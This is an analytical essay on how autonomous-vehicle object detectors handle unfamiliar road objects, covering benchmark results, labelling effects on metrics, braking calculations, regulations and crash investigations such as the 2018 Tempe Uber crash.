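In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained a closed-set detector on nuImages, a set of driving images from the makers of nuScenes. They tested it on three collections of unusual road scenes and counted an object as found if the detector drew a box around it, whatever the label. They also tested VOS, a training method that uses artificial outliers to help the classifier recognise unfamiliar objects, and their own detector, which has an extra class for such objects.

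| Test set | Unfamiliar objects | Closed-set detector | VOS | Detector with an extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% |

The closed-set detector missed more than 70% of the objects in RoadObstacle and LostAndFound, which are mostly small objects on the road ahead. It found most of the objects in RoadAnomaly, a set of pictures from the web that includes flocks of sheep and other large subjects. It gave every object it found a wrong label.

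The 61% figure for RoadAnomaly came with 6,772 false boxes, against 1,222 for the detector with the extra class. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the closed-set detector because Ilyas and colleagues treated each of its boxes as a report of an unfamiliar object, so a correct box around an ordinary car would count as false. Even allowing for this, 61% is an optimistic estimate of what a car could use.

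These results give little reason to think that ordinary closed-set detectors have become better at finding unfamiliar objects since 2022. At an IoU of 0.5, the best detectors found 20% to 25% of CODA's objects, and the 2026 detector found 26% to 29% of those in the two sets of small obstacles. This comparison is rough because the pictures differ. FindMeIfYouCan, which ran several designs on the same pictures, also suggests little improvement, since YOLOv8 (2023) missed about as many objects as the much older Faster R-CNN.

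Training detectors on examples of unfamiliar objects can sharply raise recall, the share of objects they find. On RoadObstacle, adding a class for unfamiliar objects raised recall from 25.5% to 85.2%, while mean average precision on the listed classes fell only from 42.2% to 40.6%. On RoadAnomaly, however, recall was slightly lower with the extra class.

Researchers have also reported high recall on OpenImagesRoad, a benchmark by Ammar and colleagues with 228,153 road photographs, 50 known classes and 113 unknown ones. In photographs with only unknown objects, the detectors OW-DETR++ and OpenDet had unknown recalls of 84.7% and 82.3%. Both can label an object "unknown". Each unknown class belongs to the same broad category as some known classes, as helicopters would if airplanes were a known class, so many of the unknown objects are probably "near" ones in Montoya and colleagues' terms.

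Recall also doesn't show how much the two detectors differed in average precision for the "unknown" class, which was 45.4% for OpenDet and 9.0% for OW-DETR++. OW-DETR++ put boxes around most of the objects, but it often labeled them as a related known class or gave high scores to false "unknown" boxes. In the full test, which also included pictures with known objects, OpenDet's average precision for unknown objects fell to 9.3%. This lower figure is more relevant because most road scenes contain both known and unknown objects.

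*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of road objects than CODA, with labels for 6,597 unusual objects in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. Its 206 classes include open manhole covers and wires on the ground, some of which lie too close to the road surface for lidar alone to detect. Each object has a tag showing whether its class appeared in a given training dataset, so researchers can report recall separately for seen and unseen classes.

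OpenAD counts a detection only if both its position and its name are close enough to the correct ones. For recall on unseen classes, the name must have a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 to the correct name. A closed-set detector will almost always fail this test for an unseen class, whether it missed the object or put a perfect box around it with the wrong name. OpenAD therefore suits detectors that can produce new names, and it cannot show how many of a closed-set detector's failures are missed objects and how many are wrong names.

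### How missing labels distort the figures

All these measures except AUROC and FPR95 depend on annotators labelling the unfamiliar objects, and annotators never label all of them. Suppose that in the first example they labelled only the 40 most conspicuous of the 100 objects. Of these 40, the detector mislabelled 12, the filter marked 8 as unknown, and 20 were missing from the output.

| Measure | With all 100 objects labelled | With 40 labelled |
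|---|---|---|
| Normalised open-set error | 20% | 30% |
| Unknown recall | 10% | 20% |
| Dropped share | 70% | 50% |
| Unknown precision | 50% | 40% |

The missing labels double the measured unknown recall and hide many of the dropped objects. They also lower the filter's measured precision, because two unlabelled objects that it correctly marked as unknown count as false positives. The size and even the direction of these changes depend on which objects the annotators left out.

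Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on real pictures. They started with COCO-Mixed, an existing test set of 897 pictures with labels for 433 unknown objects. After they removed a few ambiguous pictures and added missing labels, the set had 1,853 labeled unknown objects in 890 pictures. They then ran the same detectors on both versions.

| Detector | Unknown recall, old labels | Unknown recall, new labels | Wrong labels counted, old | Wrong labels counted, new |
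|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% | 1,296 | 3,755 |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 770 | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 326 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1% | 39.2% | 104 | 308 |

Recall fell by about a fifth or a quarter for every detector, and wilderness impact roughly tripled. The detectors had not changed, and their accuracy on listed classes was almost the same. The results probably changed because the original annotators had labelled the most obvious objects, which are also the easiest to detect.

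The method with the highest recall also changed, from HYP-OW with the old labels to NAN-SPOT, Zhang and colleagues' own method, with the new ones. The differences between the two are small enough that labelling decisions could determine which comes first.

The absolute open-set error can count several wrong boxes for the same object, as OW-DETR's 1,296 errors for 433 objects show, so it cannot be read directly as the number of mislabelled objects. It also depends on how many unknown objects are labelled. NAN-SPOT's error tripled, but the number of labelled unknown objects more than quadrupled, so its errors per object fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

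Missing labels also make some good detections look like mistakes. The detector in *NEST* (2026) found a slice of kiwi and a cake server, neither of which had a label in the test data. On roads, the lidar method in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) seemed to produce more false alarms than its rivals, but the researchers found that the apparent false alarms were unlabelled points. Montoya and colleagues keep AUROC and FPR95 alongside the other measures because these two avoid the problem by not using labelled boxes for the unfamiliar objects.

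Missing labels in the training pictures also affect the results. Ammar and colleagues point out that many PASCAL VOC pictures contain unlabelled objects from the 60 COCO classes that PASCAL VOC does not list, so detectors may have learned to ignore some of the near and far objects they missed in FindMeIfYouCan. For OpenImagesRoad, they kept every picture with an unknown object out of the training data so that they could test detectors only on classes the detectors had never seen. This was possible only because the dataset's annotators had labelled so many classes.

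## Why both errors are unsafe for a driving decision

A benchmark counts a missed cow in a distant field and a missed cow in the lane ahead as one error each. Only the second could cause a crash, and whether it does depends on how the rest of the driving system uses the detector's output. The argument that wrong labels and dropped objects are both unsafe has four premises:

1. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, acts on the objects that the detector reports.
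2. The class label affects how the planner treats an object, including its assumed size and movement, who has right of way and how much harm a collision would do.
3. If the detector reports nothing at a spot, the planner treats that part of the road as free.
4. Neither error comes with a warning.

If these premises hold, either error can produce a dangerous plan, though many errors have no effect on the drive. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored detection errors in two driving datasets by how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of them. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the levels they had chosen as critical.

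### What later stages take from the label

According to *SoK* (2025), an analysis of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, an error made before planning can cause a planning error only if it changes something the planner uses, such as whether an obstacle exists, where it is, what class it belongs to or where it will go next. Dropping an object removes an obstacle from the planner's input, while mislabeling one changes its class and often its predicted movement.

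The fourth depends on the third because prediction modules, including Autoware's, use the object's class. The label can also determine whether the car stops. If a cow gets a label that Autoware's settings do not mark for stopping, the stopping module will ignore it, even if its bounding box is accurate.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two nearly identical predictors to measure how much class information helps. Trajectron++ receives only each object's position and motion, while HAICU also receives the probability of each class. On a dataset that includes these probabilities, both predicted five possible paths per object. Over three seconds, the best of the five was off by an average of 0.72 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.63 metres for HAICU.

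The researchers also connected both predictors to a planner in simulation and report that the planner performed better in complex scenes when it used HAICU. This evidence is weaker because the simulated scenes came from nuPlan, a planning benchmark that contains no class probabilities.

Giving the planner the detector's class probabilities would only partly help with the cow. A planner that receives 0.67 for "cyclist" and 0.15 for "pedestrian" can allow for both kinds of movement, but none of the probabilities is for an animal that may turn round and walk back across the road.

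### Five cases

The premises do not apply equally to every error. The first case below requires a detector with "horse" on its list, and the standard road datasets do not have that class.

| Case | What the label gets wrong | Does the planner treat the lane as free? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow reported as a horse | Almost nothing | No | The car slows or stops, as it should |
| Cow reported as a parked car | Movement | No, but it may use the space beside the cow | The car passes too close |
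| Mattress reported as a car | Movement, weight and height | No | The car stops, or brakes too late if it predicts that the "car" will drive on |
| Loose tyre missed | There is no label | Yes | The car hits the tyre or brakes late |
| Plastic bag reported as a pedestrian | Harm and right of way | No | The car brakes hard for nothing |

Calling a cow a horse is harmless because the two animals are about the same size, move in similar ways and would do similar damage in a collision. A slightly misplaced box can be harmless too. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes an accuracy measure that separates safe errors from unsafe ones. The measure compares the nearest surfaces of the real and reported objects, because the car would hit the nearest surface first.

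When a detector labels a cow as a parked car, the box is in the right place, but the danger is that the driving system expects the cow to stay still. A car travelling at 54 km/h reaches a cow 30 metres ahead in two seconds. If the cow starts walking at one metre per second, it covers two metres in that time, which is enough to close a normal passing gap.

The mattress shows how much an assumed speed can matter. Kaul and colleagues calculate the braking a car needs from its closing speed and the distance left after a reaction time:

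a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car doing 72 km/h (20 m/s) with a stationary mattress 60 metres ahead has to brake firmly, at 3.7 m/s². If the system mistakes the mattress for a car moving at 15 m/s, the closing speed is only 5 m/s and the required braking drops to 0.2 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. A good tracker will measure the true speed after several frames, but by then the car is closer to the mattress.

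A wrong label can also be worse than no label. Missing an empty plastic bag is harmless, but labeling it a pedestrian may cause an emergency stop in front of a truck. A wrong label can also be worse for a real obstacle if another part of the system would have treated an unclassified object more cautiously. If lidar detects an unclassified object in the lane and the camera system then labels it "car", the vehicle may not stop because it predicts that the object will drive away. But for the cow, "parked car" is better than no detection, since the planner will at least steer round it.

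These cases also weaken the fourth premise a little. An object labelled "parked car" that starts walking, or one labelled "car" that is 20 centimetres high, doesn't fit its label, and a system could check for that mismatch. If the detector misses a tyre, its output contains nothing about the tyre that a system could check.

### How a missed object uses up braking distance

Zhang and colleagues describe the consequence of a missed object as an underestimate of the risk ahead, which keeps the planner from braking or steering away. Detectors often find an object eventually, when it is close enough to look large, so the practical question is how much road is left. For a stationary cow and a car at 72 km/h, the braking formula gives:

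| Distance at which the detector first reports the cow | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | 5.9 m/s² |
| 30 m | 8.3 m/s² |
| 25 m | 10.5 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues take 10 m/s² as the physical limit for emergency braking. The car travels at 20 m/s, so less than four seconds of missed detections can turn a gentle stop into an unavoidable collision.

In one example from the Argoverse 2 dataset, a detector failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The braking needed peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing down. A stationary obstacle would have required harder braking.

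The danger also depends on speed and surroundings. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that, in fast driving, the same probability of a perception failure reduced safety more on open road than at intersections, while in slow driving the reverse was true. The paper recommends improving perception for fast open roads first, where there is also the least time to react to a fallen load or a stray animal.

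*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines speed, orientation, distance, size and possible damage in a single safety score. Unfamiliar objects are hard to score this way because the possible damage depends on what the object is.

### Objections

A car often still brakes for an object that the detector has mislabeled, which is the best reason to think wrong labels are less dangerous than missed objects. If the detector labels a cow as a cyclist, for example, the car will probably slow down behind it. But this applies only when the correct response to the reported class also suits the real object, which is not the case when a cow is reported as a parked car. The label must also be stable. If it keeps changing, the predicted path may change too, which was part of the problem in the 2018 Tempe crash.

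Driving systems also have other ways to catch an error. Zhang and colleagues write that deployed systems often rely on several kinds of sensor and on cautious fallbacks such as an emergency stop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles by one such system, Waymo's, with human driving in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

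That is strong evidence that a whole system can be safer than its camera detector alone would suggest. But unfamiliar objects cause only a small share of crashes, so it does not show how the cars handle them, and it is weak evidence about cars with fewer sensors. Backup sensors may also miss the same objects as the camera. Suppose a camera detector misses 70 of 100 obstacles. If lidar misses 5% of those 70, both sensors miss only three or four. If the obstacles that the camera misses are mostly small and low, lidar might miss 30% of them, and both sensors would miss 21.

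Automatic emergency braking cannot fully protect against these errors either. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has given major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking standard for new cars. Its administrator said the technology had progressed less than expected, as the trucking magazine Land Line reports in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*.

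Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, propose a backup that needs no view of the obstacle. If several cars ahead leave a lane at the same spot, away from any intersection, their software infers that something is blocking it. They tested this in a simulator. The method needs at least two cars to swerve within 20 seconds, so it would not help the first car to reach a cow on an empty road.

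Errors on unfamiliar objects matter even though such objects are rare, because the safety targets are so strict. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark for market approval. Suppose a car meets an unlisted obstacle in its lane once every 1,000 hours, and its detector misses 70% of them, roughly the rate in recent tests with small road obstacles. The detector would then miss 7,000 obstacles in 10 million hours. The backups would have to work almost every time, because no more than one of those misses could end in a death without exceeding the benchmark, even if the car caused no other deaths.

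### When the car should brake

The remaining objection is that braking for everything is dangerous too. When a car should brake depends on how harmful each mistake is, and Taylor and colleagues' rule for keeping a box can also be used to make this decision. If a collision is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop (λ = 100), the car should brake once the probability that the lane contains something it should not hit exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. This assumes that braking avoids the collision and that a justified stop does no harm.

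A detection threshold of 0.5 is about 50 times higher than that. In the earlier example of the missed cow, background scored 0.67 and the four listed classes shared the other 0.33. If the planner could use that 0.33 as the probability of an obstacle, it should brake, but the threshold removes the box before it reaches the planner.

Whether the car should brake also depends on the object. If hitting a mattress is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above 4.8%. If hitting an empty bag does no harm, the car should never brake for one. A developer who does not know what the object is has to assume how much harm hitting it would do, and a cautious assumption leads to more needless stops.

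A car can also ease off the accelerator instead of driving on or stopping. Suppose that easing off needlessly is a twentieth as bad as stopping needlessly, and that easing off halves the expected harm from a collision because the car has more time to react. The table gives all harms as multiples of the harm from one needless stop.

| Probability of an obstacle | Cost of driving on | Cost of easing off | Cost of stopping |
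|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **0.05** | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | **0.55** | 0.99 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 2.55 | **0.95** |

With these figures, easing off has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a hazard is between about 0.1% and 1.9%. A car that slows early on weak evidence can therefore avoid many of the hard stops it would have to make if it could only brake or drive on.

### Why a low threshold causes false alarms

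Developers should not set the detection threshold to 0.01, because even a low rate of false alarms per frame can make a car stop too often. At ten frames per second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it reports a false obstacle in the lane in just 0.1% of them, that makes 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Neither passengers nor the drivers behind would accept a car that stopped for each one.

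The decision rule gives the same answer when the rarity of real obstacles is included. Suppose again that one appears in the lane every 1,000 hours, and that the detector always reports it. In those 1,000 hours the detector also raises 36,000 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 0.003%, far below the 1% needed to justify braking. To reach 1%, false alarms would have to fall by a factor of about 360, to about one every ten hours. The 1% threshold applies to the probability of a real obstacle given all the evidence, not to the detector's confidence score.

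Requiring three alarms in a row before braking doesn't reliably prevent false stops, because consecutive frames are similar and false detections tend to persist. If frames were independent, a false stop would occur about once in 28,000 hours, and the car would travel only four metres further at 72 km/h during the two extra frames. In an example from nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom object that stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. Responding to it would have required only light braking at any moment, but over the whole period it would have slowed a car from about 29 km/h to about 3 km/h.

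### Needless braking on real roads

Drivers have often complained about needless braking in cars already on sale. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 after Tesla owners reported sudden slowdowns while using driver assistance. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), the cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. Complaints rose after Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, but they also rose after publicity about a related recall.

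NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in July 2026 because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had about 300 complaints when the investigation began. After software updates, it counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). Owners do not report every slowdown, so these figures show the trend better than the true frequency. They suggest that developers can greatly reduce needless braking, but they don't measure whether Tesla did so without missing more real obstacles.

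Sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox robotaxi test drivers in 2024 and 2025, according to US workplace safety records that TechCrunch obtained and SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes. Zoox drivers said their test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026 when the system wrongly detected something. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

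Some of these stops probably result from the caution that unfamiliar objects require. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that phantom debris often caused the hard braking, and that researchers at the University of California, Irvine found autonomous cars often stop dangerously for harmless objects beside the road. The injury records are incomplete and give no mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate from them, but they are good evidence that a needless stop can injure people even without a collision.

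For trucks, a needless stop can be more serious. Since 2023, NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked automatically with no obstacle on the road, Land Line reports. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane. Truckers have also told regulators that an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a curve can set off the brakes.

### What safety standards and regulations require

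ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. A closed-set detector that labels a cow "cyclist" fits this description because every part is working as designed. To follow the standard, developers must look for hazardous situations they do not yet know about and show that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low. The standard does not list the objects a car must recognise.

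The European Union's more specific rules require a fully automated vehicle to detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, including debris and lost cargo, and to be able to perform an emergency manoeuvre if an obstacle appears suddenly. A table of situations for developers to consider includes animals standing in or moving into the lane, debris, and other moving objects such as shopping carts.

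The numerical requirements are narrower and cover only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that cut in. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The requirements include no similar figure for a cow or a mattress, and the table of example responses leaves out animals and debris. The manufacturer must instead devise scenarios for other "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations. A cow on a rural road is easy to foresee, so the manufacturer could not easily justify a collision with one on the grounds that the detector had no class for cows.

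On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules take two legal forms, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different treaties. Both rely mainly on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft of the Global Technical Regulation required the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving, but set no numerical performance requirements.

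During the drafting, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Other experts pointed out that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question of including animals to a meeting in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposal for the accompanying guidance would name animals and children as safety-relevant objects. Another notes that neither can be expected to respond predictably to vehicle signals or traffic rules.

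Each country that signed the treaty behind the Global Technical Regulation decides for itself whether to adopt the regulation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In early 2026, the United States had no federal regulation of this kind, and the law firm Sidley thought the country was very unlikely to copy the UN text into its own law.

None of these rules requires a car to name an obstacle correctly. A manufacturer could use a closed-set detector and still comply if other parts of the system reliably found what the detector missed, but a high mAP on the listed classes would be weak evidence of that.

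## What crash and recall investigations show

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, later published every label the car's software had given her in the last seconds before the crash, a rare level of detail. The account below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

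### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added lidar, radars and cameras. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The list therefore included the correct class, as well as a label for objects that fitted none of the named classes. The crash happened just before 10 pm on a dry road with street lighting. The car was going about 72 km/h (45 mph), and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

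| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
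| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road.

Two design rules turned the changing labels into wrong predictions. First, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so software that keeps discarding earlier ones can't detect that someone walking at 1.4 m/s has moved 2.8 metres in two seconds. Second, the software treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

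A steady label might not have been enough to predict her path correctly. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use her earlier positions again, but its prediction was still wrong because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. With a steady "pedestrian" label, it could have projected a crossing from her measured speed, although the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers. With a steady "other" label, it would have kept treating her as stationary. An "unknown" label helps only if the planner accounts for unknown objects that move.

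### Whether the car could have stopped

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up, called jerk, to 5 m/s³. Full braking therefore took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to develop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to "bicycle", the car was moving at 19.9 m/s. The stopping distance has two parts:

1. While the braking builds up, the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and covers 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.6 metres.
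2. It then brakes from 15.0 m/s at the full 7 m/s², which takes 15.0²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 metres.

The total is about 42 metres. Based on the car's recorded speeds and positions, 48 to 50 metres remained, rather than the 52 there would have been at a constant speed, because the car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. So if the software had predicted the crossing at that moment, the car could have stopped with several metres to spare. The last chance to stop within Uber's limits passed 0.3 to 0.4 seconds later.

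The software also suppressed braking for one second when preventing a collision would have required braking beyond the limits. During that second, it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms and needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay would not have applied at 2.6 seconds, because an ordinary stop was still possible. If it had applied, about 30 metres would have remained when braking began, and the car would have hit her at roughly 45 km/h.

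The delay did apply at 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first detected an emergency. About 22 metres remained, and stopping in that distance would have required braking at more than 8 m/s² even if the brakes had responded instantly. A second later the collision was still unavoidable within the braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

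Braking without the delay 1.2 seconds before impact, but with the same slow build-up, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 55 km/h. Uber later removed the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which together would have reduced the impact speed to about 40 km/h. These impact speeds are calculated from the published speeds and limits and are not results from the investigation.

### The causes the NTSB gave

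The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the labels, as the probable cause. The operator was distracted by a personal cell phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash instead of watching the road and the driving system. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and failure to do enough about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing causes. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB addressed the software's errors in a separate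 finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

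The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that after the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes. Uber then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before that impact. The new version contained many other changes, so the test cannot show how much keeping the positions helped.

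The Tempe crash is the best-documented case of unstable labels contributing to a death, but I would not use it as an example of a class missing from the list.

### Listed classes in unfamiliar views

The official document that comes closest to describing a gap in training data is about an earlier crash, on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway, and the Tesla's driver died. According to the NTSB, the weather was clear and the sun was behind the car. The automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake.

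NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) explains that the Tesla's system braked only if its camera and radar agreed. The camera's processing chip identified vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rear ends. NHTSA wrote in a footnote that the side of a trailer "would not be a 'true' target" in that collection. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla.

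The truck belonged to a known class but was seen from an unfamiliar angle, which Dhamija and colleagues call an "unknown known." Neither sensor was designed to handle a truck in that side-on position, so the radar could not make up for the camera.

NHTSA nevertheless found no defect. It surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing vehicles. Neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively on a test track when an artificial vehicle crossed its path. The NTSB similarly found that the Tesla's system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*. But Automotive Fleet reports that the NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's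 inattention due to over-reliance on automation. NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the Tesla's driver for at least seven seconds.

A Tesla also hit an overturned truck in Taiwan on 1 June 2020. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reports that the driver told police Autopilot was on and the car was travelling at about 110 km/h. Traffic cameras showed another vehicle slowing and driving around the white truck, which was lying across the highway, according to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020). The evidence is the driver's statement and video from outside the car, neither of which shows what the software detected. People often cite the crash as proof that the detector did not recognise a truck on its side, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from this evidence.

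The evidence is better for a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It stopped tracking her two seconds before hitting her, about a second after the first collision, and then classified and tracked her only intermittently. It last correctly labeled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her.

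The taxi's software commanded braking because it detected "occupied space" ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. Koopman counts this among the things that went right. But the command came only a quarter of a second before impact, so the taxi had slowed by just 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph (30 km/h), when it hit her. Braking when she entered its lane, about half a second earlier, would have avoided contact.

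The taxi then stopped, but its software wrongly registered a side collision and the car pulled over, dragging the woman about six metres. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. A person trapped under a car is an extreme example of a listed class in an unfamiliar position. The car's body also contributed by blocking much of the lidar's view, and a mapping error helped trigger the pullover.

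Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in 2025 after an electric scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The taxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the recalled software could let a stationary or barely moving taxi set off without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. The report limits the problem to certain positions beside the vehicle, so the cause could be a blind spot rather than the person's posture.

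### Animals, smoke and thin barriers

Volvo developed its large-animal detection with moose in mind, and the system had trouble detecting kangaroos in Australian tests, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). The problem appeared in these trials rather than in a crash. Autocar Pro's *Volvo Cars begins first ever Australian tests for kangaroo safety research* reports that Volvo had previously studied moose, reindeer and cows, and that its researchers described kangaroos as smaller and more erratic.

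Volvo's system had trouble recognizing kangaroos. According to Entrepreneur, a Volvo manager explained that a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands or moves. The system also misjudged distance because it used the ground as its reference, so a hopping kangaroo seemed further away in mid-air.

A simplified calculation shows how large this second error can be. Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and estimates distance from where an animal's feet appear in the picture. If the feet are actually at height y, the estimate is

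estimated distance = true distance × 1.4 / (1.4 − y)

For a kangaroo 30 metres away with its feet half a metre off the ground, the method estimates its distance as 47 metres. At 72 km/h, with the braking formula used earlier, the car would plan to brake at 4.9 m/s² when it needed 8.3 m/s². The error comes from the assumption that objects touch the ground, so adding "kangaroo" to the class list would not correct it.

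A detector that draws boxes may have no suitable way to report smoke, because smoke is not an object in the usual sense. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox taxi drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and tried to steer away. The company recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The recall is weak evidence that the software lacked a class for smoke, because the remedy "enhances existing capability" for detecting smoke, so the software already had some way of recognising it.

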